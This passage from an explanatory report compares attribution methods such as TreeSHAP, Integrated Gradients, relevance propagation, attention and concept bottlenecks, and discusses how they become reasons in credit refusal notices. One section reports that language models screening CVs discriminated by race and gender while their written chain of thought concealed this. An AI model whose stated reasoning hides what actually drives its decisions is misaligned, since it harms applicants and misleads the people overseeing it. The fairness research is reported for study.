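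According to Luzio, the subtraction requires "no linearity in features, no independence, no sampling, no locality". This is true of the sum over trees, but the decisive-split rule is an extra assumption. When the applicant is compared with someone who has neither high card use nor a short history, the rule assigns all 3 points of the third tree to card use in the card-first layout, and all 3 to short history in the other. For the whole model, the first layout gives card use 4, the late payment 2 and short history 0. The second reverses that order, giving short history 3, the late payment 2 and card use 1.

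If all four combinations are equally common, both layouts reduce the training error equally at the first split, so the data don't favor either. The problem disappears when the two people differ in only one of the tree's features, because that feature gets the whole difference in both layouts. Choosing which approved person to use is a second assumption.

Luzio uses these tables in COACH, a method that advises refused applicants what to change. It looks for an approved person who shares many leaves with the applicant and has similar features, then recommends copying that person's values on the features in the table. On every dataset, the model accepted at least 96.7% of the changed profiles, and at least 96.5% when the values came from an arbitrary approved person. Both rates were calculated without checking whether people could make the changes. On HELOC, COACH changed 58% of the features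 on average. Copying that much of an approved person's profile will usually lead to approval, so these success rates are weak evidence that the table ranks the reasons correctly.

### How TreeSHAP works

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for trees without sampling. In its slow form, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree for each possible set of known features. If a test uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch. Otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. The result is the expected output for that set, which is then used in the Shapley formula. This form is slow because 100 features have about 10³⁰ possible sets.

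The fast form handles all the sets together, one leaf at a time. Only the features that the tree tests on the way to a leaf can affect that leaf's share of the result. Each of them receives

leaf value × (o − z) × w

Here o is 1 if the applicant's value of the feature leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away, and z is the share of training cases that go towards the leaf at that test. The last factor, w, is the average share that gets through the other tests on the path, with equal weight for each possible number of known features.

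In the credit example, one leaf is worth 3, the tree's other leaves are worth zero, and all four combinations are equally common. For card use, o is 1 and z is ½. The applicant's chance of passing the history test counts as ½ when the history is unknown and 1 when it is known, so the average is w = 0.75. Card use therefore gets 3 × (1 − ½) × 0.75 = 1.125, and short history gets the same.

On longer paths, w depends on how many features are known, so the algorithm keeps a running total for each possible number of known features. The EXTEND step updates these totals at every test on the way down. At the leaf, the UNWIND step removes one feature at a time to find its w. If a path tests the same feature twice, UNWIND also removes the feature's earlier entry so that the two tests count as one. Since Shapley values are additive, the algorithm then adds the results over all leaves and trees.

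For T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to T × L × D². The brute-force method needs about T × L × 2ᴹ steps, where M is the number of features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* reports a running time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

### Two versions with different answers

The procedure above is called *path-dependent* TreeSHAP because its shares come from the training counts along each path. Lundberg and colleagues also describe an interventional version, which compares the applicant with a set of background cases, one at a time. The algorithm follows a single branch when a test sends both people the same way; otherwise it follows both branches and records whose feature value led to each.

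Suppose it reaches a leaf after using the applicant's value for a features and the background case's value for b features. Each feature in the first group gains

leaf value × (a − 1)! × b! ÷ (a + b)!

and each in the second group loses

leaf value × a! × (b − 1)! ÷ (a + b)!

The leaf worth 3 has a = 2 and b = 0 when the background case has neither high card use nor a short history, so each feature gets 1.5 in either layout. The amount of computation grows with the number of background cases, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200.

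The two versions agree if the features are independent, but they can differ a lot when features are correlated. In the correlated population from the previous section, half of all people have high card use, and 80% of those also have a short history. In the card-first tree, software given only a person's card use applies that 80% figure. Given only the history, it ignores the correlation and uses the 50% rate of high card use in the whole population.

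As a result, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives card use 1.35 and short history 0.45 in the card-first tree, and the reverse in the history-first tree. The interventional and conditional methods both give each feature 0.9 in both trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't generally estimate either the interventional or the conditional values, even with very large datasets.

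Filom and colleagues, who worked at the US lender Discover, constructed two trees that compute the same function but get different rankings. The function has two features, each of which can be low or high:

| First feature | Second feature | Share of cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 33% | 2.03 |
| High | Low | 1% | 2.03 |
| Low | High | 27% | 1 |
| High | High | 39% | 2 |

Here are the contributions for someone in the third row, worked out from these figures:

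| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests the second feature first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests the first feature first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For 27% of the population, the feature that lowers the score most depends on which of two trees the software uses. A slightly different sample of cases could easily lead training to produce the other tree, because the unexplained variance after the first split is about 0.160 in one and 0.158 in the other.

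These two trees give the same score to every possible input, so the function they compute can't justify ranking their features differently. In the previous section's feature-and-copy example, the two models gave different scores to impossible records, so one could still argue that their rankings should differ.

The path-dependent version is still convenient because it needs no background data and, as *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes, is built into XGBoost. A lender could use it without realising that the resulting reasons depend on the layout of the trees.

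CatBoost, another popular package, builds trees that partly remove the need for background data. Every node on a given level of a tree uses the same test, so the leaves cover every combination of test results. Filom and colleagues use the training counts in those leaves to calculate interventional values for the whole training set, then store them in lookup tables. This symmetry alone doesn't fix path-dependent values, since one of the two trees in the example above has it.

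### Faster calculation

Interventional TreeSHAP used to be too slow for large background datasets. The standard SHAP software processes every pair of explained and background cases. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reports an experiment with 118,108 transactions to explain and 472,432 background transactions, which makes about 56 billion pairs.

The method groups cases by pattern, so it doesn't have to process every pair of explained and background cases. At each leaf, a case's pattern is the set of features on the path whose values lead towards that leaf, and nothing else about the case matters. The software counts the background cases with each pattern, calculates the contributions for every pattern an explained case could have, and then looks up the contributions for each explained case.

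For each feature on the path, the explained case, the background case or both may lead towards the leaf. If neither does, no mixture of the two can reach it. This gives three possibilities per feature and 3ᴰ combinations for a path with D features, which made the earlier version of the method impractical for deep trees. Wettenstein and colleagues found that the result for "both" is the sum of the results for the other two possibilities, so they need to store only 2ᴰ values.

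The times below are for 100 trees on an ordinary processor:

| Tree depth | Standard SHAP software (estimated) | Fastest earlier alternative | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 12.8 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | 3 hours |

The improvement is 33-fold at depth 12 and 162-fold at depth 15. A lender can now use its entire training set as the background, which eliminates the error caused by sampling a few hundred cases. The lender still has to decide whether the training set is the right comparison group for applicants.

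Other recent work speeds up calculations for the path-dependent version but doesn't remove its dependence on layout. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) was 2.15 to 2.67 times as fast as a rival algorithm on nine test models, and the two algorithms' answers differed by less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports running 15 to 30 times as fast as the standard software on text data. It judges numerical accuracy by whether the contributions add up to the right total, which helps detect rounding errors but can't show whether the total is divided correctly among the features.

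### Uncertainty in the leaf values

An exact calculation can still use uncertain leaf values. If 30 of the 50 training cases in a leaf have diabetes, a simple tree gives that leaf a value of 0.60. Adding two cases with unknown outcomes could move the value anywhere from 0.58 to 0.62. If the leaf had only 5 cases, 3 of them with diabetes, the range would be 0.43 to 0.71.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns this uncertainty into a range for each feature's contribution. The method keeps the tests in the tree fixed, so every Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf values. In the credit example, each feature's contribution from the third tree is 0.375 times the leaf value of 3. The user chooses how many extra cases with unknown outcomes to add. To find each end of a range, the algorithm adds these cases one at a time to whichever leaf moves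 the contribution furthest.

For example, a tree predicted no diabetes for one patient. Glucose contributed 0.137 towards that prediction, body mass index 0.130 and age 0.059. With two extra cases, the ranges were 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index and 0.053 to 0.073 for age. The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, so their order is uncertain, but both are clearly above the range for age. An explanation could safely name them as the top two features without saying which came first.

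Overlapping ranges don't prove that the order could change, since the lowest value for one feature and the highest for another may require different leaf values. Zhu and colleagues note that testing the difference between the two contributions would be more precise, but leave a detailed study for later.

They also retrained the models 100 times on resampled data and found that features with wider ranges tended to vary more between retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, which average many trees, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The correlation is probably weaker for single trees because retraining can change a tree's tests as well as its leaf values, and the ranges cover only the leaf values. A lender could not tell from the ranges that the card-first tree could have been the history-first one.

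In random forests, the ranges were wider when the predicted probability was closer to 50%. The reasons given to applicants who narrowly miss approval may therefore be less certain, at least where the approval threshold is near 50%. Zhu and colleagues tested only single trees and random forests, so how well the ranges work for boosted models is not yet known.

### Describing the function or its storage

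Comparing the two layouts shows which numbers describe the lender's function and which describe how the lender stored it. The table uses the correlated population above, where half of all files have late payments and late payments are unrelated to the other features. Each cell lists the contributions of the late payment, card use and short history, in that order.

| Method | Card-first layout | History-first layout |
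|---|---|---|
| Path contributions | 1, 1.7, 0.6 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 1, 1.85, 0.45 | 1, 0.95, 1.35 |
| Leaf differences from the reference with none of the features | 2, 4, 0 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 1, 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1.4, 0.9 |
| Single-reference Shapley values, same reference | 2, 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 2.5, 1.5 |

Card use is the main reason in every row of the card-first column. In the history-first column, the main reason is short history in the first three rows and card use in the rest. Once the lender has fixed the comparison group, only the last two methods give results that depend solely on the function the model computes.

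The leaf values also depend on how the trees are stored, even though they are model-native. The lender could merge the second and third trees into one with leaves worth 0, 1 and 4. Nobody's score would change, but the applicant's leaf values would be 2 and 4 instead of 2, 1 and 3. Leaf values help an engineer find the trees that separate two applicants, but they are a poor basis for a refusal letter, because two lenders whose models give everyone the same score could give the same person different main reasons. A lender can test its own software for this by storing a small model in two equivalent layouts and comparing the lists of reasons.

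## Neural networks and language models

A neural network is even harder for a lender to interpret than a collection of trees. It passes an applicant's features through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple rule to the sum. The most common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. No single unit in a large network shows how much a feature such as card use contributed to the output. But training software already calculates how a network's output responds to small changes, and explanation methods can use the same technique.

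### From slopes to Integrated Gradients

The *gradient* of a score is the list of its slopes with respect to each feature, measured at the applicant's own values. *Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the feature's value, much as analysts multiply coefficients by values in a linear model. Suppose the three features in the lender's model, f = 2D + U + 3US, can take any value from 0 to 1. At the applicant's values, the slope is 2 for the late payment, 1 + 3S = 4 for card use and 3U = 3 for short history. Every feature equals 1, so the attributions are also 2, 4 and 3. These match the effects of switching off each feature alone, so they also add up to 9, although the score is 6.

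Slopes can also miss a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. If a lender's score rises with card use up to 80% of the limit and then levels off, a ranked list based on slopes would leave out card use for someone at 95%.

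Their solution, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the slopes along a straight line from the reference r to the applicant x:

contribution of feature j = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xⱼ dα

In the credit example, all three features rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for the late payment stays at 2. The slope for card use climbs from 1 to 4 and averages 2.5, and the slope for short history climbs from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. The contributions are therefore 2, 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 6. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, because adding up slopes along a path gives the total change.

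These are also the Shapley values, by the Owen identity from the section on LIME. The two methods agree whenever the score is a sum of products of different features, but not in general. Suppose the score is the smaller of two numbers, the reference is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the reference to the case. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

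Integrated Gradients takes much less computation than Shapley values for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following a single Shapley ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations in total. Using too few gradient calculations can change the ranking of features. If the software averages the slopes at only two points, halfway and at the end, the credit example gives card use 3.25, short history 2.25 and the late payment 2. The error is visible in the total of 7.5, which falls to 6.03 with 100 equally spaced points.

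A correct total doesn't make the path meaningful, though. Suppose the network had learned 3US³ instead of 3US. Every real applicant would get the same score, since 1³ = 1 and 0³ = 0, but Integrated Gradients would give short history 2.25, the late payment 2 and card use 1.75, reversing the order. The difference comes entirely from intermediate inputs, such as half a late payment or half a short history, which no real applicant has. Shapley values would stay the same because they are computed only from inputs with each feature fully on or off. This objection is weaker for features such as income, where the values in between are at least possible.

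### Passing the score back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, works backwards from the score. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

share passed from unit j to input i = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the unit's own share, aᵢ is the value of the input and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting them. The *conservation rule* requires the shares in every layer to add up to the score, so the features' shares do too. (Versions of the method differ in how they treat constants and negative amounts. The calculation below leaves constants out of the division.)

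Here are two small networks that give the same score for every possible input, including fractions:

- First network: 2D + U + 3 × ReLU(U + S − 1)
- Second network: 2D + 4U + 3S − 3 + 3 × ReLU(1 − U − S)

Both networks match the lender's model for all eight kinds of applicant. In the first network, the ReLU unit supplies 3 of the applicant's 6 points, which are split equally between card use and short history. In the second, the ReLU unit is off, so the features share the 6 points in the ratio 2 : 4 : 3. Each cell below lists the late payment, card use and short history in that order.

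| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2, 2.5, 1.5 | 2, 2.5, 1.5 |
| Relevance propagation | 2, 2.5, 1.5 | 1.33, 2.67, 2 |

Relevance propagation conserves the 6 points in both networks, but the late payment drops from second place to last. Sundararajan and colleagues object to the method for this reason. They argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a property they call *implementation invariance*. Path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same weakness with trees.

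These methods use a network's internals, but that doesn't make them model-native. The first network scores the applicant by adding 2, 1 and 3. Separate software then calculates slopes, scores people with half a late payment or passes shares backwards, following rules that somebody chose. Those rules may be good, but they still need defending, even when the software has access to the weights.

### The dispute over attention

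Attention weights are more plausibly native, because the network uses them to produce its output. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly mixes information between them. An attention weight is one token's share of a mix, and the weights in each mix add up to 1.

A token's contribution to the result depends on its value as well as its attention weight. If two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.5 and 10, they contribute 0.4 and 2, so the token with the smaller weight contributes five times as much. If both have the value 3, the result is 3 however the weight is divided between them. In later layers, each token also carries information from other tokens, so a large weight on "payment" may reflect the rest of the sentence.

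In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. They could also often find very different attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with "Attention is not not Explanation". They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights afterwards doesn't show that training could have produced them. They trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that the alternative weights were less useful for guiding a simpler model. But they also found tasks on which equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention weights can explain little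 about the predictions on those tasks. The exchange didn't settle whether attention weights explain predictions in general, and anyone who wants to use them as an explanation still has to test them on the model in question.

### A test of reading the network's own parts

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested a broader form of the idea, which they call the *native-readout hypothesis*. It predicts that an explanation will be more faithful, under a given test, if the method stays close to how the network reaches its decision.

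Jia and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. In one of them, ViT-Tiny, attention routes information across the whole image, so they explained it with *attention rollout*, which multiplies together the attention weights of all twelve layers. The other three, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny, keep a map of the image that gets coarser from layer to layer, so the researchers used Grad-CAM, which weights the last map by its gradients.

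Attention rollout is "native" in a looser sense than other methods in this subject. It uses the network's attention weights but multiplies them together in a way the network never does, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

They measured faithfulness by removing pixels in the order the explanation ranked them, most important first, and averaging the network's confidence in its original answer over the removal steps. A lower average means that the explanation ranked the important pixels higher. The table gives results for one training run of each network, on 198 images. RISE, in the last column, scores 4,000 randomly masked copies of each image without using the network's internals.

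| Network and its own method | Pixels set to zero | Pixels blurred | RISE, pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

The first column supports the hypothesis. ViT-Tiny's advantage also held across three training runs, where it averaged 0.211 and the others averaged 0.432 to 0.525, even though it was the least accurate classifier. The advantage came from the explanation method rather than the network, since explaining ViT-Tiny with Grad-CAM gave 0.492, about the same as removing pixels at random. Using only the last attention layer gave 0.367, so combining the layers also helped.

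Grad-CAM did no better than random order on ResNet18 and DenseNet121. On ResNet18 it produced nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Because the wafer showed through the coloured overlay, the pictures could still look as if they depended on the defect.

The other columns limit what can be concluded from this result. When Jia and colleagues blurred pixels instead of zeroing them, ResNet18 came first and ViT-Tiny fell to third. They suggest that blurring leaves traces of small defects, which penalises a method that picks out small areas. On a second dataset of photographed products, using networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, attention rollout scored worst at 0.770 and Grad-CAM on ResNet18 scored best at 0.413.

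RISE also beat every internal method on the wafers, though it lost to Grad-CAM on the second dataset. Jia and colleagues conclude that native readout helps match methods to networks but doesn't guarantee the best explanation. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of a method's directness from that of its resolution, since attention rollout also worked on a much finer grid than Grad-CAM. These results give auditors a reason to compare any internal method with random order and with a black-box method before relying on it.

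### Networks that carry their own contributions

A developer can instead build a network that computes its score by adding named terms. The simplest design gives each feature its own small network and adds the outputs. This produces the same kind of additive model used for tabular data, with the same trouble handling interactions between features.

*Self-explaining networks*, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, let the coefficients depend on the whole input:

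score = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + …

Each h is a feature or a concept, and each θ is its coefficient for this case. The lender's model fits this form in at least two ways, and both give exact, native contributions. Written as 2 × D + (1 + 3S) × U, the model gives card use 4 points and short history none. Written as 2 × D + 1 × U + (3U) × S, it gives card use 1 point and short history 3.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise coefficients that differ from the score's local slopes. For this applicant the slopes are 2, 4 and 3, which add to 9, so no coefficients can match them and add to the score of 6 unless the network includes a constant of −3. Training has to compromise between coefficients that show the effect of a small change and contributions that add to the score.

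A model that decides by vote offers another way to get contributions. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) explains classifiers that make many predictions, each from a random subset of the input, and choose the most common answer. The method divides each winning vote equally among the features in its subset. The votes are native to the model, but dividing them equally is still a convention. If the lender's model voted on every pair of the applicant's features, with the third feature set to zero, two of the three pairs would score above 2.5 and produce votes to refuse. Card use is in both pairs and gets 1/3, while the late payment and the short history are in one each and get 1/6 each. These contributions add up to 2/3, the share of votes for refusal.

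### Concepts between the input and the decision

Contributions from single words or pixels are hard to interpret even when they are exact. A *concept bottleneck* first converts the input into named concepts and then predicts the answer from those alone. A lender could use a network to estimate "irregular income" and "recent missed payments" from bank statements, then add up the two values with fixed weights. Training needs examples labelled with the right concepts as well as the right answers. The second step is easy to interpret, but the first is still an ordinary neural network, so the contributions don't show how it arrived at "irregular income".

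The names may also be incomplete. Training rewards accurate predictions, so a concept's value can come to encode useful information that its label doesn't cover. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a value labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The reported contribution can be numerically correct but still mislead a reader about what influenced the decision. In hiring, an explanation could attribute the effect of gender discrimination to an applicant's interest in sports.

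### Steerling-8B and its five conditions

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, applies the concept bottleneck to a language model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution, if its training satisfies five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the output.
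- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters a variable.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for that kind of alteration.
- *Interpretation*: the description of each variable correctly tells people what it encodes.
- *Coverage*: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

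The lender's usual list gives card use 2.5 points instead of 4, so it fails the agreement condition for any tolerance below 1.5. Gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature here, but it fails completeness. When features interact, one number per feature can't both predict these effects exactly and satisfy completeness.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to restore masked tokens in order to meet the validity condition for words. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token and may never encounter gaps in training, so removing a word can produce an input unlike their training data, similar to the impossible records that some Shapley methods score. Steerling-8B's training data included huge numbers of gaps, and Guide Labs kept masking tokens in users' prompts during the final stage of training so that prompts with gaps would also resemble that data.

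The model scores the influence of each input token with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the reference. This is better motivated than a reference of zero, but the path from the mask to a real token passes through mixtures of the two, and training used only masks and real tokens. The scores also don't generally predict the effect of masking a token, as the 2.5 for card use shows. None of Guide Labs' four interpretability measures tests the token scores.

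For concepts, the model splits its internal state before choosing a token. The score for each possible token, called a *logit*, becomes

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept's term is its activation multiplied by how strongly its direction favours that token. Guide Labs used 33,732 named concepts, including 38 for references to demographic groups, and three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The later versions use at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time.

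The split is exact partly by definition, because the model calculates the residual by subtracting the concept parts from its internal state. The three parts would add up even if the concepts were useless, so the value of the split depends on how small the residual is and whether the concept names are right. Guide Labs encourages a small residual by randomly dropping parts of it during training. It also tried removing the residual entirely, which would have guaranteed full coverage, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

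### How well the concepts describe the output

Guide Labs designed the model, the concept library and the interpretability measures, and evaluated the system itself, so these results need outside replication. It reported them at three stages of training:

| Measure | First stage | Second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
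| Match between names and favoured tokens (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

The first row includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of an output a person could interpret. It also counts contributions by size, regardless of sign. If the named concepts added 5, the unnamed ones subtracted 4 and the residual added 1, concepts would count for 90% of the output, although the residual would equal half the final logit of 2.

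For the second row, another language model judged whether the tokens that a concept favours match its name. Guide Labs also showed people the words most associated with each concept in the training text. Participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%. They rated the machine-written names 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50. These results support the names as descriptions of the text, but the study didn't test what the trained model's own variables encode.

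A fourth measure, the error in detecting named concepts, stayed at 0.002. This is weak evidence of accurate detection because each concept is rare. The system that labelled the training data assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each held-out passage, so a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have an error of about 0.0023.

The evidence on leakage is indirect. The overlap in the third row, which nearly doubled during instruction training, measures how much information the named and unnamed parts share, not whether "sports" has also come to encode gender. Early in training, Guide Labs guarded against leakage by often replacing the model's concept values with the correct labels. It phased this out in the second stage because correct labels aren't available when people use the model.

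After the first stage, researchers tried to steer the model's writing by adding a concept's own direction to its internal state. About a third of the concepts they tried never became active, however strongly the direction was added. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such changes in training. On that account, the method met the nativeness condition but failed the validity condition, which shows why the conditions need separate checks. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to these changes, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

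Steerling-8B scored lower on average than open models of similar size. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six such models released from 2023 to early 2025 averaged about 58%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against about 45% for five such models. Concepts may account for only part of the gap, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data.

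Guide Labs compared performance more directly by training smaller models with and without the concept module. Adding the module slightly changed how performance improved with computing power, and the reduction in performance didn't grow with scale. Extrapolating from the smaller models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. This is good evidence that concepts needn't reduce performance more as models grow, though the models tested were much smaller than today's leading models.

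### Reasons that a language model writes

An employer can also give a CV to a general language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The reasons are easy to read and may mention experience, qualifications or gaps in employment. But the model generates them as further text, and ordinary training does not ensure that this text matches the calculation behind the decision.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models for race and gender bias in hiring. They used commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. When they made the task more realistic by adding a company name, a description of its culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates by race and gender reached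 12%, even when the models were told to avoid bias. Earlier studies, using simpler tasks, had suggested that such an instruction was enough.

The models could also infer a candidate's demographic group from details such as college affiliations. The resulting bias didn't appear in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before answering. An employer checking that reasoning for discrimination would have missed it.

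A difference in interview rates between groups doesn't identify which candidates were affected. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates from one racial group got interviews, but only 38 of 100 otherwise identical candidates from another. At least 12 of the matched pairs got different decisions. For many of the other rejected candidates, race may have made no difference, and an explanation that didn't mention it could be accurate. Finding the affected cases requires changing the details that indicate race in each CV and running the model again.

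Karvonen and Marks also found directions in the models' internal activations that correlated with race and gender, and edited the activations to remove that information while the models made their decisions. The bias usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, with little loss of performance. Removing the information changed who got an interview, which is stronger evidence that the models used it than finding it in the activations, because a model can store information without using it.

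Token attributions have an advantage over written reasons because software calculates them from the model's response to its input. In principle, they can give a candidate's college a large negative contribution even if it doesn't appear in the written reasons. But simple methods can miss a trait that several details reveal. For example, a model might take off 1 point if either the name (A) or the college (B) suggests that a candidate is a woman. If a CV contains both clues, removing only one doesn't change the score. If the penalty is written as A + B − AB, both slopes are also zero. Integrated Gradients gives each clue half a point, which can push both down the list. Grouping the clues before ranking avoids this, as it does for duplicate columns in a lender's data.

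### Preferences for positions and punctuation

Token attributions can also favour certain words or positions in a text for reasons unrelated to the task. To measure this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (*Explanation Bias is a Product*, 2025) created a task with nothing to learn. In one version, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on the task ten times each from different random starting points. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

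Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, and recorded the top-ranked token in each text. An unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions first about 5% of the time. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position. The top-ranked tokens from Integrated Gradients were spread more evenly over the positions, but the method favoured full stops over commas. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the patterns were too strong to be random.

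Some of these preferences may come from the models. A network that has learned nothing useful can still respond a little more to the first token than to the others, and a faithful method should show that. But different methods gave different patterns for the same trained model, so at least some of the bias comes from the methods. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that disagreed most with the others tended to be the most biased, both in this experiment and in a second one on real English sentences. The newer model wasn't consistently less biased, and models with less bias towards positions tended to have more bias towards particular tokens.

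Moving a section of a CV or changing its punctuation could therefore alter the order of the ranked reasons, even when the candidate's qualifications stay the same. An employer can look for such biases by training a copy of the model on shuffled labels and checking which tokens the attribution method still ranks first.

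## From contributions to the reasons a person is given

After calculating every feature's contribution, a lender must still set aside the features that helped the applicant, combine those that measure much the same thing, decide how many to name and put them into words. Each step can change the reasons the applicant reads.

### Four steps from numbers to a notice

Nair and colleagues worked through the process on simulated data that imitate credit-card applications. They trained a neural network on ten features and refused anyone whose predicted probability of default was above 25%. Their reference took the 75th percentile of each feature and had a predicted probability of 1.6%. One of the refused applicants had a probability of 85.8%. Here are that applicant's contributions in log-odds, first with every feature switched separately and then with related features switched together:

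| Group | Separate contributions | Their sum | Contribution as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.850 (accounts 30 days late), 1.712 (amount past due), 0.984 (accounts 60 days late) | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Age of credit history | 1.565 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Recent inquiries | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card and loan utilisation | −0.001, −0.024 | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Balances | 0.028 (average card balance), −0.201 (total debt) | −0.173 | −0.328 |

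A notice that listed the four largest separate contributions would include late payments three times. Grouping the contributions leaves only two adverse reasons, late payments and the age of the credit history.

The order of the steps also affects which reasons the applicant is given. If the lender discards the negative contributions before grouping, the average card balance remains as a small adverse reason. If it groups first, the balances together count in the applicant's favour and drop off the list.

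How many reasons to give is a matter of judgement. For a second applicant, who had a probability of 29.4%, credit history accounted for 59% of the gap from the reference, inquiries for 36%, balances for 4% and utilisation for under 1%. Nair and colleagues name only the first two. A lender that always gives four reasons would also list balances and utilisation, which hardly affected the score.

The wording of a notice can mislead even when the ranking is right. The CFPB commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. Most people would take that to mean too short a residence. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, one applicant lost points for having an old credit file, and a notice that said "length of credit history" would have led that person to think the file was too new.

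Nair and colleagues would prevent such cases by constraining the model. For six of the ten features, their network could not lower its predicted risk when the feature got worse. The constraint did not reduce accuracy here, with an AUC of 0.797 on new cases against 0.787 for an unconstrained network. They also want the score to change smoothly, because a model with steps can treat two nearly identical people very differently. Requiring smoothness would rule out ordinary scorecards as well as trees, which seems too strict, since a scorecard's points are easier to explain than anything a smooth neural network offers.

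### Why a group's value is not the sum of its members' values

In the table, the contribution of credit history rises from 1.565 to 1.785 when the lender groups the features, even though credit history is alone in its group and the model and the applicant are the same.

Grouping features can change their attributions because Shapley values split every interaction equally among the features involved, and a group counts as one feature. Suppose 3 points appear only when features A, B and C are all adverse. Treated separately, each feature gets 1 point. If the lender merges A and B, the points are split two ways instead of three, so the combined share of A and B falls from 2 points to 1.5, while C's rises from 1 to 1.5.

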